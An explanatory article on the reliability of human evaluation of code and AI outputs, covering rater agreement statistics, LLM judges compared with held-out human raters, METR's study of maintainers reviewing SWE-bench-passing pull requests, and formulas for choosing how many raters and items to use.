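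Pooling works here because the task is mostly to ignore irrelevant text. The crowd had more trouble deciding whether a comment contained a summary. One comment began "this is a hack, but I guess". All the professionals left it blank, because to a programmer a hack is a clumsy fix and the comment doesn't explain what the function does. The crowd's pooled answer was "this is a hack". Eberhart and colleagues suspect that workers felt they should highlight something and didn't know enough to be confident leaving a comment blank.

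Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, cite this study as their reason for not using Mechanical Turk. They hired 30 professional programmers with an average of 9.3 years' Java experience. Each spent about three and a half hours rating summaries of 210 methods and earned $60 an hour, so the panel cost roughly $6,300.

Haque and colleagues justify hiring programmers by saying that crowd workers agree with one another less and lack expertise. That is true of individual workers, but they leave out the pooled result, which two of the same researchers had published three years earlier. A better reason was that their raters had to judge whether a summary was accurate, which, unlike filtering out clutter, requires understanding the code.

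The professionals didn't agree very closely either. On a four-point scale, two of them gave the same answer about 45% of the time. Random answers would match 25% of the time if all four were equally common. When rating how similar two summaries were, they differed by one point in 42% of cases and by more in 11%. Haque and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as legitimate difference of opinion, and they don't report a figure for agreement corrected for chance.

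The raters also judged the machine's summaries more accurate than the human ones, though less complete. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the summary is accurate) to 4 (strongly disagree), the machine's summaries averaged 2.64 and the human ones 3.05. In one example, the machine's summary was "build a query from the given string", while the human one mentioned the syntax of a particular plugin and got a worse accuracy score. The raters had years of Java experience but saw only the method itself, so they may have marked down project details that they had no way to check.

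### Three panels and how often they disagree

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* compares LLM judges with individual people on three existing sets of ratings. The first has 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, which three people each scored from 1 to 5. In the second, six volunteers scored 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well they captured what had changed and how well they explained why. The third has 124 Java methods that nine computer science students scored from 1 to 5 for readability. The last two sets are not machine-generated, since people wrote all of the commit messages and the Java methods come from real projects.

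| Ratings | Raters per item | Alpha | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries: content | 3 | 0.75 | 8% |
| Code summaries: conciseness | 3 | 0.52 | 4% |
| Code summaries: fluency | 3 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Commit messages: what changed | 6 | 0.57 | 45% |
| Commit messages: why | 6 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Readability | 9 | 0.23 | 7% |

The volunteers had a higher alpha on "why" than the three raters had on fluency, yet half of the messages are listed as contested in the last column. This is partly because the paper defines "contested" differently for each panel. With three raters, all three scores must differ. With six, the highest and lowest scores must be at least two points apart. With nine, no more than two people may have given the panel's median score.

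The number of raters affects these percentages even if the raters are equally good. Suppose every rater gives the right score 80% of the time, a point too high 10% of the time and a point too low 10% of the time. Three such raters would all give different scores on about 5% of items. With six, the highest and lowest scores would be at least two points apart on about 20% of items. So the percentages can't show that people find commit messages harder to judge than code summaries.

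An overall alpha can hide how much agreement varies between messages. All six volunteers gave the same score for "why" to 21% of the messages, but their alpha was only 0.40 on the contested half, compared with 0.69 overall.

### What nine students' ratings are worth

Readability had the lowest agreement by a wide margin. If we treat its alpha of 0.23 as the reliability of one student's score, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a panel's average:

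three students: 3 × 0.23 / (1 + 2 × 0.23) = 0.47

nine students: 9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73

The average rating from nine students can therefore be usable even when they disagree a lot. With three students, the most common number in published studies, more than half of the variation in the average would be noise. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 14 students. These figures are approximate because alpha isn't quite the single-rater reliability that the formula uses. Using the average alpha between two students, 0.18, would give a reliability of 0.40 for three students and 0.66 for nine.

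The 0.73 does not measure how well the students' average would match that of professionals, who may, for example, care more about clear names than about short methods.

### Comparing a judge with one person

The readability ratings also show how an LLM can seem to be a better judge than people. Mistral Large, the best commercial judge in the original study, reached an alpha of 0.28 with the students' pooled label, while the students reached only 0.23 with one another.

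But the two numbers measure different things. The model is compared with the median of nine people, which cancels out many individual errors, while each student is compared with other individual students. A fair test would compare each student with a median too. The researchers did this by removing one rater, taking the median of the other eight, and measuring how well the removed rater matched it. They repeated this for every rater, and the combined result was 0.40, well above the model's 0.28.

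Reliability theory predicts a rise of about this size. A single score with reliability R₁ should correlate with the mean of k other raters at √(R₁ × R_k), where R_k is the reliability of that mean. For eight students, R_k is about 0.70, and √(0.23 × 0.70) is 0.40. An alpha and a correlation differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but the calculation explains why the held-out rater does so much better than the raw agreement suggests.

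The table gives four of the nine comparisons in the paper. The judges are the best ones from the original studies.

| Ratings | Among raters | Judge with pooled label | Held-out rater with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages: why (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: what changed (GPT-4) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Python summaries: content (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

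In the top two rows, the judge scores above the raw agreement but below the held-out rater. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, so these rows show only that the judge's apparent lead disappears, not that people are better. In the other seven comparisons, the judge is significantly worse than the held-out rater.

The method needs at least four raters to work well. With three, the held-out rater is compared with only two others, and pooling two scores removes little noise. Many published panels are therefore too small to give a fair human baseline for LLM judges.

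### Why disputed items favour the machine

Other researchers had noticed that LLM judges seem to do best on the items people dispute most. On the Python summaries whose content all three raters scored differently, GPT-4 Turbo had an alpha of 0.41 with the pooled label, compared with −0.02 among the raters themselves. This might mean that the model can score summaries accurately even when they confuse people.

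Most of this effect comes from selecting summaries on which the raters disagreed. Suppose a summary deserves a 4, and three raters give it 2, 4 and 5. It counts as disputed because those three happened to differ. An outsider who usually gives sensible scores will probably give it a 4, which matches the median. The outsider looks more reliable than the raters, but only because nobody used the outsider's scores to choose the summary. On another summary, the outsider might have been the one to give a 2.

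*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tests this by holding out one of the three human raters, using the other two to decide which summaries are disputed, and treating the held-out rater as the judge in the model's place. On content, the held-out rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4 Turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting disputed summaries therefore gives an ordinary rater at least as large an advantage as it gives the model.

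Each commit message had six raters, so a second check could use three volunteers to decide which messages were disputed and the other three to provide the scores for comparison. For "why", GPT-4's lead over raw human agreement on disputed messages was 0.24. The lead fell to 0.06 in the comparison with a held-out rater and to 0.03 when the panel was split. GPT-4 keeps a small advantage of 0.07 when it and the volunteers are each compared with individual raters.

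The paper also tests three models from earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They don't consistently match the human labels better than the older judges did. Their alpha was 0.60 to 0.64 on "why", below GPT-4's 0.75, and 0.17 to 0.19 on readability. These scores don't measure how well the models understand code, because a model gets a lower alpha if it is stricter than the raters, even if it ranks the items the same way, or if it flags faults they missed. Two methods that combine several judgements from a smaller model, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, did much better on readability, at 0.52 and 0.46.

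The students' ratings are too noisy to separate most of these judges. The researchers also calculated a score that is 0 for random answers and 1 for agreeing with people as well as another person would. For readability, 16 judges scored between 0.61 and 1.13. The confidence interval for the lowest-scoring judge, a small Mistral model, overlaps with the one for GPT-5.5.

### Graders who disagree with themselves

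As with the fiction readers, low agreement about code could reflect stable tastes or noise. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this. Its 28 graders were students at King's College London, paid to grade first-year students' Java simulations of predators and prey competing. They included eight third-year undergraduates, 13 master's students and seven doctoral students, and most had never graded before.

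The graders worked in seven groups of four. Everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments, independently and with a shared marking guide, on a 14-step scale from F to A++. Average agreement was very low:

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Average change on regrading, in grade steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| Elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
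| Documentation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.6 |

AC2, a relative of the AC1 coefficient, is much higher than alpha because the grades cluster, with only about 10% of assignments below a B−. The graders usually gave grades close to each other's but could barely tell a better assignment from a worse one.

The graders disagreed even about correctness, which sounds objective. One program completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Its grades for correctness were D, C−, B+ and A+. The two harsher graders pointed to the windows, while the other two gave more weight to the features that the students had added. A more precise marking guide could settle how many marks to deduct for such a bug. Another program received two Fs, an A and an A+, probably not because the graders differed in taste or expertise, but because only some of them followed an instruction to delete duplicate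 files that stopped it from running.

To test whether graders were consistent, the researchers repeated one assignment from the first batch in the second, two weeks later. Six of the 28 graders noticed. Of the other 22, only one gave the same grade on all four criteria both times. In interviews, however, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently. The last column of the table shows the average change in grade, which seems to include the six who noticed and so may be slightly too low.

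These changes are large enough to explain much of the disagreement within the groups. If four people had identical standards but each varied as much as these graders did on correctness, their highest and lowest grades would still differ by a little over three steps on average, assuming roughly bell-shaped errors. Messer and colleagues class a gap of more than three steps as poor reliability. The estimate is rough because each person regraded only one assignment.

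Seniority made no clear difference. The group with the highest agreement had three master's students and an undergraduate, and the group with the most doctoral students came second. People with at least a year of grading experience changed their own grades less, but there were only four of them.

Raters can agree much better than this about code. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for code that models had translated between programming languages and 0.75 for code written from a description. These correlations aren't directly comparable with alphas, and the task was also easier to agree on. The raters judged short pieces of code instead of whole programs, and the instructions defined each score from 1 to 5. The quality probably varied more too, since the code came from 12 models of very different sizes.

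## Code changes judged by the maintainers of the software

Most of the raters in the code studies above never had to work with the code they scored, but *maintainers* do. They run an open-source project, decide which proposed changes (*pull requests*) to merge into its official code, and deal with the consequences. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers judged changes written by language models. Most of these changes had already passed automated tests.

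### What the tests miss

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that people have since fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Two sets of tests then run on the changed code, as the research group Epoch AI explains. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code and should still pass after the change. The model gets credit if both sets pass.

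Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a change can pass while fixing one case of a bug and leaving another. They also don't check whether the code follows the project's conventions or whether the next person will understand it, both of which matter to maintainers. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes another problem at the database project Apache DataFusion, where much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. A benchmark built from real bugs can't measure how often models solve problems nobody has.

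### Four maintainers, 343 changes

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. It contacted them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the sample sizes for each model, 265 of the changes had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and were included as a side check.

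METR also included 47 human-written changes, the original fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The projects' usual automatic checks weren't running, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook any missing tests.

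Hiding whether AI wrote a change matters because maintainers may react to the mere suspicion that it did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) collected 1,786 changes that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. Maintainers gave no reason for most of these labels, and some of the reasons they did give amounted to saying that the change looked AI-generated. METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old fix.

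The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. For the models, METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected and reported the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate. The gap was 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after dividing the acceptance rate by 68%. These two gaps imply the following averages:

| | Share of AI attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% |
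| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% |
| Accepted, divided by 0.68 | 33.4% |

So the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

METR sorted maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes into poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to solve the problem properly. Maintainers gave all three reasons for changes that had passed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

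The choice of judge also greatly affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. METR warns that both estimates require extrapolation, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

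METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers eventually merged 84% of 567 pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code. Those developers chose their own tasks, often tidying code or writing documentation, and could respond to reviewers, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the 39%.

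METR (2025) had earlier asked its own staff to review 15 changes by an AI agent. The staff found none ready to merge and estimated that each would take an average of 42 minutes to fix. The tasks were much larger than those in the later study, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average compared with about 17, so the result doesn't show that staff are harsher than maintainers.

### Human-written changes as a check on the raters

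Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so METR couldn't calculate how well its raters agreed. The two scikit-learn maintainers could have reviewed some of the same changes, but METR divided the work between them at random.

The human-written changes partly fill this gap. Each had already passed review, so their 68% acceptance rate is a kind of percent agreement between the project's original decision and a new one. Kappa would not be useful here because the original decision was always to accept. Maintainers rejected about 61% of the AI changes that passed the tests, but this control shows that they also rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their projects had merged.

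Some of those rejections may reflect changed standards rather than noise, and many of the rejected changes were close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to mergeable. Even when METR counted any change above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were about half their test scores.

Further evidence suggests that expert reviewers often disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

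The 68% is itself uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals treat the baseline as exact. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the gap from METR's 2.7 points to about 4.3. The gap remains clear, since it would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 39%.

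### What dividing by 68% assumes

Suppose a share q of the test-passing AI changes truly deserve merging. Maintainers accept a good change with probability s and wrongly accept a bad one with probability f. The share they accept is then

a = qs + (1 − q)f

If all the human changes are good, their acceptance rate estimates s, which is 0.68. Dividing a by s gives q only if f is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the adjustment credits the models with those mistakes. The correct formula is q = (a − f) / (s − f), which gives these results when a is 0.39:

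| Bad changes wrongly accepted | Test-passing AI changes that deserve merging | Gap from the test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 24 points |
| 10% | 51% | 28 points |
| 20% | 40% | 34 points |

METR's side check gives some evidence about f. The 31 changes that had failed the tests covered 27 problems, and maintainers approved a failing change for only one problem. METR treats that change as a valid fix that the tests wrongly rejected. This is possible, since OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, but the maintainer could also have made a mistake. The observed rate is low, but with only 27 problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. Maintainers probably find bad changes harder to spot when they pass the tests.

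Maintainers accept some faulty code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. When merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked much like the rest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that results varied by agent. Within 90 days, projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the three other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Neither study can estimate f, which would also require counting the bad changes that maintainers rejected. METR could measure f by planting faults in some of the human-written changes.

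The adjustment also assumes that maintainers accept good AI changes as readily as good human ones. If maintainers recognised some of the old human fixes and approved them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

### Four other maintainers might disagree

METR calculated its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. A computer randomly draws code changes from the study, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the result. It does this many times and uses the spread of the results as the interval.

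Each of these new sets contains decisions by the same four people. If the pytest maintainer is unusually strict, that strictness affects every set and doesn't widen the interval. The interval therefore estimates how much the result would vary if these four maintainers had reviewed other changes of the same kind, not how much it would vary with four other maintainers.

The results for each project suggest that this could matter:

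| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, a difference too large for the standard errors to explain. Pytest may have higher standards, its problems may be harder to fix cleanly, or its one maintainer in the study may be strict. Nobody else judged the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. A separate baseline for each project would help correct for a strict maintainer, but each baseline would rest on only about 16 human changes.

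We can estimate the uncertainty crudely by treating the three gaps as a random sample from many projects. Their mean is 28.2 points, with a standard error of 7.6, almost three times the published one. With only three projects, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 61 points. All three gaps are in the same direction, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that there may be no gap at all. But the study provides little evidence about the gap's size in other projects, and having the same four people review another thousand changes wouldn't help much.

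### Evidence from newer models

The newest model METR tested is now more than a year old. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, and says that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. This is one maintainer's unblinded impression, but it is a reason not to apply METR's acceptance rates to current models.

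According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined what would make a solution mergeable. Unit tests, rubrics and other automated checks then grade the models' solutions. The score is the average of five attempts, and an attempt gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

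FrontierCode, like HealthBench, doesn't require an expert to read the finished work, so it can miss faults that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results. FrontierCode is not a substitute for repeating METR's blind comparison using 2026 models.

### Ten volunteers from LinkedIn

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Joanna Szych and Anne Schwerk relied on volunteers instead. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 to write a program that builds a family tree of species from DNA sequences. Each model made three attempts. The researchers fixed simple errors that stopped the programs from running, ran seven tests on them, and chose one program per model for the volunteers to review.

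The questionnaire was advertised on LinkedIn for about five weeks in the summer of 2025. One post in a group for Python developers had more than 50,000 views, yet only ten people replied, most of them experienced employees of large companies. The task was unpaid and demanding, since respondents had to read three whole programs and rate each on 14 statements.

The reviewers noticed problems that the tests couldn't detect. They criticised GPT-4.1's program for poor comments, missing documentation, a chaotic structure and settings written directly into the code. Asked which program they would choose to work with, six picked Claude's and four DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's had passed five tests and Claude's only two. (The researchers say they chose mainly by test results, but another of Claude's attempts had passed three.)

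The six-to-four preference for Claude is too weak to interpret, because ten people would split at least that unevenly about three times out of four if the two programs were equally popular. The rejection of GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, because the chance that nobody would choose it is less than 2% if all three programs were equally popular.

This design has roughly the opposite weakness to METR's. All ten people reviewed the same programs, so the researchers could have measured agreement, but the study included only one program from each model, written for a single assignment. Adding a hundred volunteers would give a more precise measure of what developers think of those three programs, but it would add almost no information about the models. The volunteers also didn't have to maintain the code, and people who answer a long survey on LinkedIn may not be typical developers.

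### Opinions about AI code in general

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who make software by describing what they want to an AI tool: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of six statements about the quality of AI-generated code, such as whether it is often fragile. This doesn't establish that expertise makes no difference to judging code, because they used a power analysis to choose a sample size that would detect medium-sized differences and could have missed small ones.

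However, the participants weren't rating the same code. Each recalled whatever they had made, and the professionals used AI for paid work more often than the non-developers did (69% compared with 28%). A professional who finds subtle faults in a payment system and a beginner whose hobby website keeps crashing may both say that AI code is fragile. If they rated the same program, though, they might give it very different scores, and one might find a bug that the other missed.

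The answers about behaviour fit this explanation. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. However, both the behaviour and the experience levels are self-reported. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match, 25 described their experience differently when asked again about four weeks later.

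### The person who asked for the code

METR switched from its own staff to maintainers because maintainers know what their projects need. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well outsiders can stand in for the people who will use the code. The study collected cases in which developers had chosen between two AI outputs during their own work. Three engineers then judged 30 cases from each of three settings, and 13 LLM judges rated a larger set. The table shows how often the engineers' majority and the best LLM judge made the same choice as the original developer. The LLM figures count only cases where the judge made the same choice after the order of the two options was reversed.

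| Setting | Majority of three engineers | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code in an editor | 83% | 68% |
| Answering a coding question in a chat | 70% | 67% |
| Editing code on instruction | 67% | 56% |

The engineers' 67% is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give, since with only 30 cases the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the original developers, who may have chosen quickly or for idiosyncratic reasons. But the developers also knew what the code was for, while the engineers had to infer it from the surrounding file or the request.

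In chats, the LLM judges favoured longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. When judging completions and edits, the LLM judges gave less weight than developers did to whether the code was explicit and clear.

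## How many raters and how many items

METR's published interval accounted for chance in the selection of code changes but not in the selection of the four maintainers. A short formula accounts for both, and researchers can use it to decide whether to pay for more items, more raters or more ratings of each item.

### The error of a measured difference

In the software company example, two systems each summarise the same N bug reports. R people share the rating work equally, and K of them score both summaries of each report. The difference between one person's two scores counts as one rating, so there are N × K ratings in all.

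Each rating is the true average difference between the systems plus three kinds of deviation:

- The *item* part arises because some bug reports suit one system better than the other.
- The *rater* part arises because some people lean towards one system, for example because they like long summaries and it writes them. General harshness doesn't count here, since a harsh rater marks down both summaries and the effect cancels.
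- The *residual* is everything else, such as a slip of attention or one person's reaction to one particular summary.

If these parts are independent, their variances add up. Averaging over N bug reports divides the item variance by N, and averaging over N × K ratings divides the residual variance by N × K. The rater variance shrinks only with the number of different people, because someone who leans towards system A does so in every pair. Two hundred ratings from that person contain the same lean 200 times. So:

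error variance = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × K)

The standard error of the measured difference is the square root of this sum. The sum should include the rater term whenever a study generalizes from its raters to other people like them. A company that only cares about the opinions of three particular managers can leave the term out if those managers are the raters.

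### Dividing up 600 ratings

Let the item variance be 0.6, the rater variance 0.1 and the residual variance 1.2, and let the company be able to afford 600 ratings. These are the standard errors for different ways of using them:

| Raters per pair (K) | Pairs (N) | Rater term left out | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.114 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
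| 10 | 60 | 0.110 | – | 0.148 | 0.124 |

One rater per pair gives the smallest error in every column. The residual term is 1.2/600 however the company divides the ratings, but the item term falls as the number of pairs rises.

The number of different raters matters more. With one rater per pair, going from three raters to thirty cuts the standard error from 0.19 to 0.08 for the same number of ratings. With only three raters, the standard error would still be 0.18, the square root of 0.1/3, even if they judged a million pairs. With the same variances, the median study in Mei and colleagues' survey, with three raters and 170 items, would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the choice of raters would account for at least three-quarters of the error variance.

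Recruiting and training extra raters costs money. If training each rater cost as much as ten ratings, training thirty raters would leave money for only 300 ratings. The standard error would then be 0.097, still about half the lowest that three raters could achieve.

There are two practical reasons to use more than one rater per item. First, new items may be expensive. The best K is √[(cost of a new item / cost of a rating) × (residual variance / item variance)]. With the variances above, three raters per pair is best when preparing a new pair costs 4.5 times as much as rating one. Second, agreement can be calculated only if some items have more than one rater. Rating 50 pairs twice and 500 once is enough to calculate it, and raises the standard error (without the rater term) only from 0.055 to 0.056.

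### A leaderboard from three raters

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark and found that variation between raters had undermined its results. Eight language models had summarised the emotion of sentences in up to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each scored all eight models' emojis for 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings.

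The usual analysis averages the three raters' scores and tests whether the gap between two models is consistent across sentences. By this test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, none did. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on which rater was left out.

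Their analysis implies a rater variance of about 0.14 and a residual variance of about 1.3 for the difference between two models, so the values in the 600-rating example are realistic. Part of the rater variance came from different reactions to emojis. One rater's ranking of the models correlated at 0.95 with the number of emojis each model produced, while another's correlated at −0.26.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may not be enough, because there may be no real difference between the eight models. If all eight were equally good, three raters who disagreed as much as the study's did would still produce an average gap of about 0.4 points between the top and bottom models. The observed gap was 0.34.

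A study with few raters can at least report each rater's results separately. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) had only four raters, but gives the average difference between the AI's score and the human's for each of them. The differences ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points, all in the AI's favour. The direction of the result therefore didn't depend on one rater, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

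Better instructions can also reduce the rater variance. Anand (2026) tested this in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using LLM judges instead of people. On questions from MT-Bench, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 18 judges with a general rubric, but only three with the benchmark's own instructions, a ten-point scale and reference answers. One judge was enough when the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each separately, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. People may respond differently to these changes, but a pilot study could test this for much less than the cost of fifteen more raters.

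### One rater per item, or more than ten?

Published advice on the number of raters per item seems contradictory. Two studies recommend one, and two others often recommend more than ten.

Riley and colleagues found that, for the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who had marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. Three translators had rated each document, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. The researchers measured stability by how often one simulated study confirmed another, meaning that every significant difference in the first pointed the same way in the second.

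The formula predicts this, because both designs drew on the same pool of translators and only the item term changed. Riley and colleagues also found that having the same person rate all systems' translations of a document, rather than assigning translations freely, roughly doubled stability for German. Each rater's harshness then affects every system equally and cancels when the systems are compared, as in the company's study. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-experts.

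Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, looked for the smallest number of labels needed to show which of two text generators was better. Their method adds labels one at a time and stops once one generator's share of the wins is far enough above 50%. They collected choices from ten Mechanical Turk workers on each of 500 pairs of sentences, and resampled these to compare strategies. The table shows the average number of labels needed for a decision at a stated confidence of 99.9%. They ran the harder comparison twice, on different days.

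| Workers per pair | Easy comparison | Harder comparison, first run | Harder comparison, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 356 | 281 |
| 2, plus a third if they disagree | 43 | 519 | 430 |
| 5, majority vote | 70 | 671 | 668 |
| 7, majority vote | 98 | 823 | 954 |

Majority voting is wasteful here because it treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote alike. But the figure of 356 is probably too low, since a fifth of the simulated studies with one worker per pair ran out of pairs before reaching a decision. The stated confidence isn't guaranteed either, because the researchers checked their stopping rule after every pair and the inequality behind it requires a sample size fixed in advance.

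In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the comparison of two models with human labels. They fitted their simulator to five sets of real labels, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about tweets on jobs. One simulated model answered exactly as people do, and the other was a noisier copy. The researchers then tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and recorded the smallest budget that revealed the better model. Each cell in the table gives that budget and the number of raters per item that worked best with it.

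| Labels | Match with the most common label | Match with the full split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
| Offensive language | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, 1 rater | 250 labels, 40 raters |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, 100 raters | 250 labels, 240 raters |

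*Forest vs Tree* supports using more than ten raters per item within a budget of about 1,000 labels, but mainly for one kind of question. Its results come entirely from simulation, and the real job tweets had only five labels each, so the figure of 240 raters is extrapolated far beyond the data.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulator for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference between two models in *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's score and the average human score. But when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human scores, extra items helped more than extra raters.

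### What the study is trying to estimate

These results conflict much less once we separate the quantities they estimate.

When a study estimates the average difference between two systems, raters' random errors on different items cancel out. Unreliable scores for individual items therefore don't matter, and one rater per item is best, provided that many different people take part. The studies by Riley's and Thorleiksdóttir's groups are of this kind.

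Absolute errors don't cancel, because a distance is never negative. Suppose people's scores for an item have a standard deviation of 1, and a model's repeated answers vary as much. Model A's average answer matches the human average exactly, while model B's is 0.2 too high. The measured errors are then:

| Responses per item | Model A's error | Model B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
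| 25 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With one response per item, noise almost completely hides B's fault. A budget of 2,500 responses can cover 2,500 items with one response each or 100 items with 25 responses each. The random error of the gap is about the same in both designs, but the gap itself is five times larger in the second. This is why Homan and colleagues want many raters per item.

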